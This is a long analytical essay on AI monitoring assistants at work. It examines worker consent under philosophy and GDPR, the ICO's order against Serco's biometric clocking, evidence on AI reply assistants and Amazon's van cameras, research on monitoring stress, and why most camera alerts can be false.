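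Another part of the complaint is that staying in a job is weak evidence of consent when leaving would do the worker serious harm. David Hume made a similar point about governments in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He wrote that people who say citizens consent to their government by remaining in the country might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he could jump into the sea. A delivery driver has far better options, but losing a job can still be expensive. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that Pennsylvania workers with at least six years' service who left struggling firms had long-term losses averaging 25% of earnings a year. Drivers with less service would probably lose much less, though in the United States some would also lose their health insurance.

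Leaving also does little good if the next employer has the same cameras. The delivery company UPS put satellite tracking in its vehicles in 1991, according to Jacobin, and Netradyne, Amazon's camera supplier, had already recorded more than 100 million minutes of driving before Amazon hired it. An employer could attract privacy-minded drivers with camera-free vans, and perhaps pay them less, only if applicants could tell which employers monitor workers, and many employers do not disclose it. Some of Amazon's drivers quit over the cameras in 2021. Quitting may have spared them the monitoring, but it did not change the policy, and Jacobin reports that the system is now in most of Amazon's vehicles.

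In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that focusing on whether workers can leave misses the main problem. She argues that an employer who gives orders, punishes disobedience and does not answer to the people under its command is governing them. She calls this government private because the governed have no say in it. A right to leave does not change that, just as a dictator whose subjects may emigrate is still a dictator. Most workers also do not negotiate their employer's powers, because the law by default gives employers any authority that a contract or statute does not take away. On Anderson's view, the form was wrong because Amazon could set such a rule for 75,000 people, and for the 800 firms that employed them, without any of them having a vote.

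In the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen replies that employers compete for workers and lose money when trained staff leave, and that many workplace rules exist to protect workers from one another. His argument is strongest for workers who know the rules in advance and can find employers with different ones, which is more true of an experienced programmer than of a delivery driver.

Some workers also take to monitoring willingly. The sociologist Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers enjoyed treating beating their production quotas as a game, which they called "making out". By playing it, they accepted the system that drew more work out of them (Qin and Cheon 2026, *Labor, Capital, and Machine*). A driver who tries to keep a perfect safety score may be doing much the same. But this explanation may not fit everyone who likes a tool. KC Pangan, a San Francisco driver who tested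 Amazon's glasses, told Bishop that the best thing about them was having his hands free, and he may be right. A better question is whether he could put them away without consequences, and during the trial he did sometimes go back to the handheld device.

### Is consent the right test?

Workers accept many conditions without being asked to consent to each one. Cooks must wash their hands, bank tellers work under cameras, and airline pilots take alcohol tests. A pilot who refuses the test cannot fly, and few people would call that unjust. The test is acceptable because drunk pilots can kill passengers and no gentler method detects them as well.

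If that is right, whether the driver signed matters less than whether a van camera's benefits justify the intrusion and whether the company could get them with less data. But an employer that assesses its own monitoring will usually find it justified, so someone else must be able to reject the employer's reasons.

Collective agreement is one way to give workers a real chance to refuse. The law professor Valerio De Stefano argues that workers can hardly refuse surveillance without risking their jobs, which is why European countries have brought unions and workers' representatives into decisions about it. A union can refuse on behalf of everyone, so no single worker has to stand out. But if most drivers accept face scans in exchange for a pay rise, a colleague who objects on religious grounds is no freer to refuse.

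Individual consent is still useful because it lets one person refuse what everyone else accepts. This matters more the closer a device gets to the body or mind, and little for a camera pointed at a till. For some devices, even consent may not be enough. De Stefano would ban employers from collecting data on workers' brain activity and from any processing meant to track their emotions, even if the workers agreed.

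### What office workers thought they would need

In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues studied what would make agreement at work genuine. In August 2022 they recruited 15 people from ten organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, and held five focus groups and one individual interview, each lasting about 90 minutes. The participants included managers, software developers, researchers and people with experience of union organising.

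The researchers asked the groups to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app that collects data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and tells users about their wellbeing. Nobody had to use Amellio, but managers encouraged it. The groups judged the arrangement by the standard of Planned Parenthood, an American sexual health organisation, which holds that consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They then discussed three possible improvements: a clearer consent screen with separate choices for each kind of data, a meeting with a manager and one of the app's developers, and a government rule on employees' health data.

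Participants liked parts of these, but none of the three solved the problem. One praised the new screen but still felt it assumed they would say yes. Several distrusted the meeting, which one described as "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another would not raise objections that might reveal to a manager that they were autistic. However, one participant thought it was fine for an employer to ask all its staff at once, and objected only to a manager singling out an individual.

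The groups also found weak points in the five conditions. Some thought requiring enthusiasm was too strict, since people often give up data they would rather keep in return for a service they want. That seems right, because people can agree to something reluctantly and still agree freely. Participants who built AI systems doubted that an app could always let users withhold some kinds of data and still work, since a sleep tracker, for example, needs data about the user's sleep.

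Their proposals went well beyond changes to the consent screen. They wanted employers to leave the app off until a worker chose to turn it on, guarantee that no one would be penalized for refusing, let workers question managers as a group, and accept oversight from an outside body. One suggested that the employer skip the app and give each worker $500 to spend on their health, without asking how they spent it.

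The most useful proposal was to keep managers from knowing who had signed up, so that they could not treat refusal as a bad sign. But this works only for tools that people can use unobserved. It would not work for drivers' smart glasses, for example, because a supervisor can see who is wearing them.

These findings list obstacles to consent but cannot show how common each one is. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were all white or Asian, highly educated and mostly employed in technology. The participants were also reacting to a hypothetical app. Warehouse and delivery workers, who often have less bargaining power, would probably find it harder to refuse. The study took place at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells workplace software, though its conclusions are not favorable to such products.

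In a later study, *Sensible and Sensitive AI for Worker Wellbeing* (2024), Das Swain and colleagues showed office workers descriptions of systems that varied in what they recorded and who saw the results. Workers preferred systems that recorded screen time or physical activity to those that used cameras, and resisted systems that automatically shared the results with other people. The study measured which systems workers found acceptable, not whether they could refuse them.

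In a January 2026 opinion article, Koustuv Saha, one of Chowdhary's co-authors, argues that a worker who clicks "yes" once cannot foresee what an AI system will infer from data it collects all day, every day. He also concedes that there are no reliable public figures on how many workers use AI wellbeing tools.

### Why European regulators distrust employee consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, sets conditions much like these. Article 4 defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. Under Article 7, an organisation must be able to prove that it obtained consent and must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Anyone judging whether consent was free must also pay close attention to whether a contract depended on consent to data use that the contract did not need. Amazon's form would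 probably fail on that point, since delivering a parcel does not require a scan of the driver's face.

Recital 43 of the GDPR rules out consent as a legal basis where there is a clear imbalance of power between the person and the organisation, and gives public authorities as its example. Recitals are explanatory notes at the start of an EU law that guide courts but do not bind them. The European Commission's 2012 draft also named employers. The final text dropped them, and under recital 155 national laws may set conditions for employee consent, so the GDPR does not forbid it.

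Regulators have nonetheless come close to ruling out consent from workers. The EU's privacy regulators concluded in a joint opinion of 2017 that employees are almost never in a position to give, refuse or withdraw consent freely. Their successor body, the European Data Protection Board, repeated the warning in its 2020 guidelines but gave an example of valid consent. An employer asks the people who sit in one part of an office whether they agree to appear in the background while a film crew works there. Those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming, so refusing does not leave them worse off.

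Few monitoring assistants would pass that test. Amazon's glasses would pass only if drivers could do the job just as well with the handheld device, without getting longer routes or worse ratings for keeping it.

Distrust of workers' consent does not in itself give them a right to refuse. An employer that cannot rely on consent can use another of the GDPR's legal grounds, such as carrying out the employment contract or pursuing its "legitimate interests". It then does not need workers' permission, but it must show that the data use is necessary. European law in effect gives more weight to the employer's justification than to the worker's agreement, and regulators judge that justification.

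### The order against Serco Leisure

Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, and on 23 February 2024 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ordered Serco Leisure and associated organisations to stop using face recognition and fingerprint scans to record when staff arrived and left. The scanners covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. They were not monitoring assistants, because they did not help anyone do their job, but the ICO's reasoning applies to assistants as well.

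Serco had installed the system in 2017 because, it said, some staff had misused sign-in sheets and identity cards, for example by clocking in for absent colleagues. Staff had no real choice. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO’s Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, Serco made the scans compulsory in its written procedure and warned that employees who refused could face disciplinary action. Cook and Carter's *Processing biometric data* recounts that when one employee complained, Serco offered a conversation with a representative of the software supplier and told the employee to keep using the scanner.

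Serco relied on three grounds other than its staff's consent, and the law firm DLA Piper explains why the ICO rejected them.

| Serco's legal ground | Serco's argument | The ICO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The employment contract | It had to record hours to pay staff correctly | Recording hours was necessary, but scanning faces was not, since cards or fobs would do |
| Legitimate interests | Scans would stop staff abusing the other systems | Serco gave too little weight to the intrusion and did not show why it could not discipline the culprits |
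| Duties under employment law | Rules on working time, the minimum wage and tax required attendance records | Serco did not name a specific legal duty at the outset, and did not show that it needed biometric data to meet one |

The imbalance of power between Serco and its staff counted against the company even though it never relied on consent. The ICO found that Serco had not told staff how to object or offered them another way to clock in, and thought staff might not have felt able to object even if it had. A company therefore cannot avoid the problem of pressure by not asking for consent, because whether workers can say no also affects whether the monitoring is fair.

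The lawyers who commented on the order differ over what an employer could do instead. Cook and Carter struggle to think of a workable legal basis for collecting biometric data other than explicit consent. DLA Piper accepts that consent is possible but warns that the imbalance of power will count against the employer unless staff can genuinely refuse, which means always keeping another way to record attendance. But if a card works well enough for those who refuse the scan, it is hard to explain why the others need the scan.

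This reasoning is strongest where a simple substitute exists, such as a card or fob for clocking in. It would be harder to apply to a van camera that warns a drowsy driver, because a card or fob can't do that. A regulator would have to ask whether the camera could warn the driver without identifying them or sending the clip to a manager.

The order gave Serco and the other organisations three months to stop the scans and delete the data they were not legally required to keep. By then the scanners had been in use for nearly seven years. According to Cook and Carter, the case reached the regulator because an ICO employee noticed face recognition at one of the leisure centres.

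## Do these assistants help or harm the workers who use them?

A regulator weighing an employer's reasons for monitoring, as the ICO did with Serco, has to know what the monitoring achieves and how it harms workers. Few studies have tested a tool that both helps and monitors workers. Since about 2020, economists have tested AI tools that help with a task, often in customer support. Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s, mostly without AI and often where it gave workers no help.

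### Suggested replies for customer support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time diagnosing the problem.

The assistant read each chat as it happened, suggested replies to the agent and linked to the company's technical documents. Its developer built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by the best agents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore. On average, they followed 38% of them.

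Agents could start using the assistant only after a three-hour training session, and only two people ran those sessions, so members of the same team got it at different times. In October 2020 about 5% of a typical team had it, and by January 2021 about 70% did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's work changed after getting the assistant with how the work of agents without it changed over the same months. Managers chose who trained first and may have favoured their stronger agents, which would exaggerate the gain. The researchers tested for this by using the date when the first person on each team got access, which an individual agent's ability should not affect. The gains were at least as large.

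With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, or about 0.3 more on a base of two, and customers were about as satisfied as before. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

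The job also became more pleasant. Customers wrote more politely and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. Some agents also seem to have learned from the tool. During outages, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had mostly ignored it did not. That estimate is rough because outages were rare.

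It is not clear whether agents earned more, because the researchers had no data on pay. Managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of an agent's pay, so faster agents may have earned more, unless the company then raised the targets.

The study also did not measure the effect of monitoring, because the company timed and rated its agents whether or not they had the assistant, and managers reviewed some of their chats every week. The 15% gain came from adding suggestions to a job that the employer already monitored closely.

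A newer experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba found smaller gains. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that Alibaba gave an assistant to about half of 5,940 support agents, chosen at random, for four weeks in early 2024. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before, so agents solved no more problems.

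The gains were small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats, and 18% of those with access never used one. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant had about four times the effect of having access to it.

The best fifth of Alibaba's agents did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. The agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones took longer to return to each customer after switching chats when they used the assistant. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked.

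Agents at both companies could ignore the assistant, so the gains come from people who used it when they thought it would help. Neither study tested compulsory use. Alibaba's system recorded whether an agent sent, edited or ignored each suggestion. Nothing indicates that Alibaba judged agents on these records, but an employer that did, as Accenture judges staff on logins, would push its best agents towards a tool that made their work worse.

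### What cameras do for drivers

Amazon defended its van cameras with figures from a pilot that ran from April to October 2020 and covered more than two million miles. In a statement that appears in HotHardware's *Amazon Forces Delivery Drivers To Agree To Constant Biometric Surveillance*, the company reported that accidents fell by 48%, distracted driving by 45%, driving without a seatbelt by 60% and stop-sign violations by 20%. If the cameras caused these declines, drivers benefited a great deal, because they were in fewer crashes.

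The figures show that drivers had fewer accidents once the vans had cameras, but Amazon mentioned no comparison group of vans without them, so the cameras may not have been the reason. Lockdowns had cut traffic on American roads in April 2020, which makes the pilot hard to compare with any earlier period. New drivers also improve with practice. If Amazon picked depots that had just had a run of accidents, accidents would probably have fallen even without cameras.

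Amazon did not give the number of accidents either. American drivers had about 1.8 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2020, or about four in two million miles. Amazon's rate was probably higher, because delivery vans stop constantly and the company probably counted scrapes that were never reported to the police. If its rate was ten times higher, a 48% fall would be from about 36 accidents to 19. If the comparison period covered the same distance, numbers that small would be consistent with a true reduction of about 10% to 70%.

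The fall in distracted driving has a different weakness as evidence, because the camera itself counted the distractions. A driver who learns which head movements set off the alert can lower the count without paying more attention to the road. *Optimal Duration of In-Vehicle Data Recorder Monitoring to Assess Bus Driver Behavior* therefore calls for statistical analysis of real near-misses and accidents to establish that a warning system works.

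In 2017 Bell, Taylor and colleagues, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, reported a better-controlled trial of monitoring systems in 315 vehicles at two companies over about two years. Some drivers saw a warning light in the cab after a harsh manoeuvre. Others saw the light and also reviewed videos of their own risky driving with a supervisor, who coached them. A control group got no feedback. Risky driving fell much more among the coached drivers than in the control group, with odds about half as high. The warning light alone made no clear difference, so the trial gives little support to the hope that a camera can keep drivers safe without a manager seeing the footage.

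An alarm alone may do more to reduce drowsiness than it did to reduce harsh driving. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied Australian trucks with cameras that detect when a driver's eyes stay closed too long. An alarm in the cab cut these events by 66% compared with no warning. When the system also alerted the employer at once, so that someone could contact the driver, the reduction was 95%. The study again relied on the device's own counts, and one of the researchers has worked for its maker, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the difference from harsh driving makes sense, because drivers who are nodding off may not know it, while those who brake hard usually do.

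Some drivers welcome these systems. In *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, a study of truck drivers' fatigue, 33 participants discussed how eye and speed monitors, satellite tracking and electronic work diaries might help drivers rest and follow the rules. The diaries, for instance, warn drivers when a break is due. No participant raised privacy as a concern. They may have decided that safety was worth the loss of privacy, or they may not have thought to mention it.

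### The industry's wider case

*How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience*, published in October 2025, makes a detailed case for these tools. It comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. ITIF notes that workplace injuries and illnesses cost the United States $176.5 billion in 2023, and argues that sensors can warn workers who get too close to machinery, lift badly or overheat.

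ITIF objects to calling all of this surveillance. In its view, the word implies that an employer suspects its workers, which does not fit a sensor that stops a forklift from hitting someone. It wants lawmakers to regulate how employers use data rather than the devices themselves. The same location sensor can account for everyone in a fire evacuation or track workers when they are off duty, and only the second use is objectionable.

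The distinction is sound, but workers often cannot tell which side of it they are on. A driver who knows that the van has a camera does not know what a manager will do with the clips next year. ITIF also opposes bans on keystroke tracking, partly because overusing it hurts morale and drives staff away. That risk does little to restrain employers when workers do not know about the monitoring or cannot easily find a job without it.

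ITIF's most impressive figures come from equipment that can help workers without monitoring them. In one pilot, grocery workers wearing back-support suits did 8% more work per shift and reported 30% less back pain. At the logistics company DHL, warehouse staff with smart glasses picked items 25% faster. That is a gain for DHL, but it benefits the workers only if their pay rises or the work gets easier. ITIF accepts that employers sometimes turn such gains into unreasonable targets.

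There is less evidence for wearable warning devices. In a small Swedish study in 2020, Lind and colleagues gave 15 warehouse workers clothing that vibrated when they bent or reached too far, and the workers spent less time in awkward postures. It would take a far larger and longer trial to establish whether such habits last and whether they prevent back injuries years later. ITIF describes sensors that can warn a worker before heatstroke but gives no figure for cases prevented. Such warnings could plausibly help, since heat can impair the judgment a worker needs to notice the danger. They also don't require a permanent record, although the worker has to be free to stop work when a warning sounds.

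ITIF acknowledges that monitoring can produce errors, such as when a truck driver loses points on a safety score for braking hard to avoid a deer. It thinks workers should be able to challenge such flags.

### Does monitoring make people work better?

Researchers have found that monitoring has little effect on workers' performance, though employers most often use performance to justify it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled earlier studies. The final version, published in 2023, combined 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It also found that monitoring raises stress whatever form it takes, although workers had better attitudes towards employers that monitored more openly and less invasively.

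In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, a separate analysis of 70 samples, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached much the same result. They expressed each effect as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Studies included | Job satisfaction | Stress | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −.10 | .11 | −.01 |
| In laboratories | −.10 | .00 | −.03 |
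| In workplaces | −.13 | .16 | .04 |
| With feedback from the monitoring system | −.31 | .27 | .05 |
| Without feedback | −.10 | −.02 | −.02 |
| With performance targets | −.25 | .04 | −.01 |
| Without targets | −.08 | −.01 | −.02 |

These correlations are small. If employers monitored half of all workers and half of all workers felt stressed, a correlation of .11 would mean that about 55 in every 100 monitored workers felt stressed, compared with 45 in every 100 unmonitored workers. Monitored workers were also slightly more likely to engage in counterproductive behaviour (.09), such as slacking or wasting the employer's resources, which many employers install monitoring to prevent.

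The rows on feedback are the most relevant to monitoring assistants, which by definition give the worker something back. Workers were less satisfied and more stressed when the monitoring system gave feedback. This evidence is only suggestive, because Siegel and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance and it compares different studies. Feedback may also mean quite different things to the person receiving it, since a useful suggested reply helps a call-centre agent with the next sentence, while a falling score is a warning. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly, though such a study would be very useful for understanding tools like Patty, which offer both.

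Laboratory and workplace studies differ in their findings on monitoring and stress. Laboratory researchers can decide who is monitored, which lets them isolate its effect on stress, but the monitoring is brief and nobody's job depends on it. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Workplace studies involve real jobs, but nearly all of them compare people whose employers monitor them with people whose employers do not. A call centre that monitors heavily may also have angry customers and too few staff, either of which could cause stress. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably underestimate the harm, which seems right, though workplace studies could also overstate it.

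Another problem is that half the studies in that analysis date from 2009 or earlier. They mostly tested simpler systems than cameras that infer distraction or software that rates tone of voice. Newer tools monitor more and make more personal inferences, so the old averages may understate their effects. The averages could also overstate those effects if people have become used to being tracked.

In a review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) suggests that opposite effects may cancel out to produce the average of zero for performance. Monitoring might make one worker try harder and another do the bare minimum, or have both effects on the same person. König also co-wrote the 2022 analysis, so his review does not independently confirm it. He calls for studies that follow workers over time.

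Some studies do find gains. Bhave's *The Invisible Eye* (2014) used records of employees over time and found that those whose employer assessed them more often had better call quality. The assessments measured call quality, so this fits the common experience that people improve at whatever their manager checks. Siegel and colleagues also mention an experiment in which airline captains saved fuel when they had a target to meet. Saving fuel is easy to measure and hard to fake, unlike friendliness.

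### Stress, injuries and pace

California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026) cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 56% of monitored workers felt stressed at work, compared with 40% of others. The correlation of .16 in the pooled workplace studies would produce about the same gap, so the two kinds of evidence agree. Neither shows whether the monitoring or the stress came first. California Labor Lab writes of "psychological harms" and recommends a ban on continuous monitoring, which goes further than this comparison alone can support.

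It is similarly hard to isolate the effect of monitoring on injuries. In 2023, Gutelius and Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers and found that 41% had been injured on the job and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. But scanners time nearly everyone in these warehouses, so the survey had no unmonitored group for comparison, and heavy lifting would cause some injuries even without scanners.

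*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) helps explain how monitoring could add to the risk. Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of them. Scanners and badge barcodes feed a system that calculates each person's rate of work, and managers step in when the rate is too low. The system misses some of the work people do, so workers and managers have to sort out the discrepancies. Workers responded with what they called "tricks" to manage their numbers. Sixteen interviews cannot show how often this happens, but they do show why a rate that managers act on can hurt people when a scan count alone would not. Workers who know a manager will act on a slow hour have a reason to skip a stretch or lift a heavy box alone.

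In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders described a 2020 internal Amazon project called Soteria. According to the staff, the project linked injuries to the pace of work and found that the risk fell when Amazon stopped disciplining slow workers early in the pandemic. The team recommended making that pause permanent, but Amazon did not. Amazon responded that the analysis was unsound and that a later internal review had rejected it. The pandemic also changed much else in warehouses, so even a sound analysis would have struggled to isolate the effect of the pause. The scanners kept recording throughout the pause, so if the staff's account is right, monitoring did less harm once managers stopped punishing workers over the results.

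### Watched by software or by a person

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) asked whether people mind monitoring more when software does it. In the first of four studies, 107 people recalled a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy under the AI and being more inclined to resist it.

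The next two studies used students on video calls. In the second study, 157 students worked in groups to think up themes for a theme park. Some saw an account in the meeting that the researchers had invented and named "AI Technology Feed", while others met a research assistant who would monitor them. After three minutes, every group got a message that it was not coming up with enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for the park. Students who believed that AI was monitoring them performed worse and criticised the monitoring more. The third study repeated this with 117 students, but showed the research assistant only as a name on the screen so that the two conditions looked alike. The results were similar.

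Schlund and Zitek think this happens because most people doubt that software understands context, so they try to behave in ways it cannot misread. One student who took exams under AI monitoring described trying to become "like a mannequin". People expect a human supervisor to understand what they meant, and often overestimate how well the supervisor does. If this is right, a van driver under a camera may worry that checking a mirror will look like distraction, and the worry itself takes attention away from driving.

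The final study tested a remedy by asking 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either software or a person monitored them. The researchers told some that the monitoring was meant to evaluate them and others that it was meant to help them develop. When software monitored people to help them develop, they felt they had lost less autonomy and were less inclined to resist.

Employers could wrongly conclude from this that they need only describe monitoring differently. The study changed only what participants were told, and they had no time to find out whether it was true. A real call centre could describe its software as coaching and then use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. Workers would notice within a few months, and the description would stop helping. Any who did not notice would be accepting the monitoring because of a false belief, which would not be informed consent.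 None of the four studies had an unmonitored group, so they show that people mind being monitored by software more than by a supervisor, but not that software is worse than no monitoring.

Other research suggests that people mind monitoring most when a person uses the results to judge them. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), whom Schlund and Zitek cite, found that when tracking was for people's own development, they felt freer if software alone gave them feedback than if a person did. Wolff and Niessen, psychologists at the German university FAU, gave 886 people scenarios to consider. According to FAU's *Article published* (2025), when managers could see a monitoring system's data, people felt it invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about being evaluated and accepted the system less. These were reactions to imagined situations, and people may adapt to real ones. But they are consistent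 with the reaction of the truck drivers who were happy to have a diary that reminds them to rest.

### Which benefits need the worker's identity, and which harms come from discipline

An assistant can give many of these benefits without a lasting record of who did what.

| Benefit | What the tool has to know | Who has to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested reply | The text of the current chat | The agent |
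| Drowsiness alarm | Whether the driver's eyes are closed now | The driver |
| Phone call to a drowsy driver | Which truck it is, now | A dispatcher, for a few minutes |
| Coaching on risky driving | Clips of a particular driver | A coach |
| Bonus for safe driving | A particular driver's record over months | Whoever sets pay |

Nothing in the first two rows requires identifying workers while the tool is running, but building the tool can. The software company's assistant worked partly because its developer knew which past chats came from the best agents, so somebody had to rate agents at some point. However, a developer can learn from a sample of old chats and doesn't need to keep rating everyone who uses the finished tool.

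Coaching requires identifying the driver, and Bell and colleagues' trial is good evidence that it works. An employer can fairly say that a system that only flashes a light would lose most of the safety gain. It is less clear why the coaching worked. Drivers may have learned from seeing their own mistakes, or they may have driven more carefully because a supervisor was now watching and could punish them. If they learned from their mistakes, a coach with no power over their jobs should do as well, but if they were avoiding punishment, part of the benefit comes from the threat. The trial did not test which explanation is right, so no employer can claim to know.

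Some of the harm would occur without any threat of discipline. The best agents at Alibaba did worse because the assistant interrupted their routine, and that would happen even if nobody saw their scores. Drivers who dislike having a camera on their face would dislike it even if nobody reviewed the film. Ravid and colleagues found extra stress regardless of how employers monitored. Still, the threat of discipline seems to account for much of the harm. Anxiety rose when managers could see the data, and satisfaction was lowest in the studies with targets or feedback.

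The effect on workers also depends on what the employer punishes. Someone who texts at the wheel endangers other people, and an employer that could never act on it would be failing them. The threat of discipline encourages that driver to be safer. Disciplining a warehouse worker for a slow hour can make the work less safe, because the quickest way to raise the rate is often to take a risk. The same van camera can create both pressures if a company uses its clips to stop phone use and its timestamps to ask why a delivery took four minutes. The safety figures that justify the camera are not evidence for the second use.

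## Who checks the assistant when it is wrong about a worker?

In early 2021 Amazon put Netradyne cameras in the vans at one of its Los Angeles depots. When another car cut in front of a driver there, whom Vice called Derek, a robotic voice told him to "maintain safe distance", and the event counted towards his weekly score. Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021) draws on interviews with six drivers and a delivery company owner, and on an internal Amazon document about the scoring. Together, these sources show how a camera's wrong inference can affect a worker's pay.

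### From a car cutting in to a lost bonus

The camera recorded a following-distance event when a van was 0.6 seconds or less behind another vehicle, which is about eight metres at 30 miles an hour. The gap is the same whether the van crept up on the other vehicle or that vehicle swerved in front of the van, so a camera that measures it perfectly will still flag drivers who did nothing wrong.

The camera uploaded a clip of each event to a system that Amazon and the delivery company could open. No manager watched live. As Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union explains, the device selects the clips that go to managers.

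Amazon then divided the week's events by the number of trips. Delivery companies with the top rating, "fantastic", typically had no more than five following-distance events per 100 trips. A company with 20 drivers makes about 100 trips in a five-day week, so it could miss the top rating if other cars cut in front of its drivers six times that week. Distractions had a similar limit. Each driver also got a weekly rating, from "fantastic" to "poor".

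Money depended on these ratings. The owner who spoke to Vice said the cameras cost delivery companies hundreds of dollars a week in lost bonuses. Another owner warned drivers by text that any single event would cost them their own bonuses. Di Stefano reported in *Amazon Installed Cameras to Track Drivers. New Documents Reveal How They Work*, citing confidential documents, that the camera data could affect the delivery companies' profits.

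Amazon had an online portal for appeals, and a spokesperson told Vice that a team of employees manually reviewed every appealed event so that errors would not affect drivers or delivery companies. But the driver in Los Angeles had contested events without success. Another driver said that his delivery company had asked Amazon for the images behind his flagged events and got no answer. A driver in Oklahoma said his managers would not take up an appeal unless he already had clear evidence, which is hard to get when someone else holds the recording. False events cost the delivery company owner's business money, but the owner called appealing futile because there were too many events to review and little chance of overturning one.

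Accounts from seven drivers with grievances cannot establish how often the cameras were wrong. But the accounts agree on details, such as alerts for checking a mirror, and the internal document confirms the scoring rules the drivers described. Amazon told Vice that sign and signal violations had fallen by 77% since the cameras were installed. As with its distraction figures, part of the fall may come from drivers learning to avoid triggering the camera. Several said they had begun stopping twice at stop signs, once at the line for the camera and again where they could see the crossing traffic.

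### What drivers have reported since

The complaints have continued. *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023) quotes a driver whose colleague scratched his beard and got a violation for using a phone, which he disputed. Eidelson (2026), in *What Trump Delivered for Amazon*, heard from drivers the cameras had flagged for yawning, for drinking water, or because their breasts hid the seatbelt. A Massachusetts driver said he lost points for singing along to a song, according to *Workers need to organize for a mass general strike* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), a partisan source reporting one man's account. The cameras were still in the vans in late November 2026, according to *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026).

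These mistakes have different causes, and a better camera would fix only some of them. Mistaking a driver scratching his beard for one making a phone call is an error of perception, which more training data should reduce. When another car cuts in, the camera detects the event correctly, but the rule assigns fault to the wrong driver. When a driver sips water, the camera is also correct, and the dispute is over whether drinking is dangerous enough to punish, which only a person with the power to change the rule can settle.

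Amazon told Royle that its collision rate had fallen by 35% since the cameras arrived. It told Eidelson that a limited number of trained staff look at footage, only after a safety event, and that drivers and delivery companies can dispute anything they think is inaccurate. That promise is broader than the one it made in 2021, but the company didn't say how many disputes succeed. Netradyne has begun to automate coaching and incident response with software agents, according to FleetOwner's *Netradyne unveils AI platform to improve fleet safety and operations* (2026). If a fleet uses these agents in place of a manager, it loses one of the few people who might have watched the clip and noticed the mistake.

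### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that a camera catches 95% of real lapses in attention and wrongly flags only 1% of safe moments, and that a driver lapses in one moment out of every thousand. These numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic. Over 100,000 moments the camera would produce the following:

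| | Moments | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real lapses | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Safe moments | 99,900 | 1% | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, are real, even though the camera judges about 99% of all moments correctly. Safe moments far outnumber unsafe ones, so even a small error rate on them produces most of the alerts.

Even if the camera caught every lapse, still only about 9% of its alerts would be real. Cutting false flags to 0.1% of safe moments instead would raise that share to 49%, and cutting them to 0.01% would raise it to 90%. The rate of false flags therefore matters far more for a driver's record than the catch rate that a vendor is likely to advertise.

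The score is also a poor guide to who drives well. In the same example, a driver who never lapses gets 1,000 alerts, the typical driver gets 1,094, and one who lapses twice as often as the typical driver gets 1,188, only 9% more. A manager who ranked the three by alerts would probably get the order right, but a bad intersection or a week of heavy traffic could easily reverse it.

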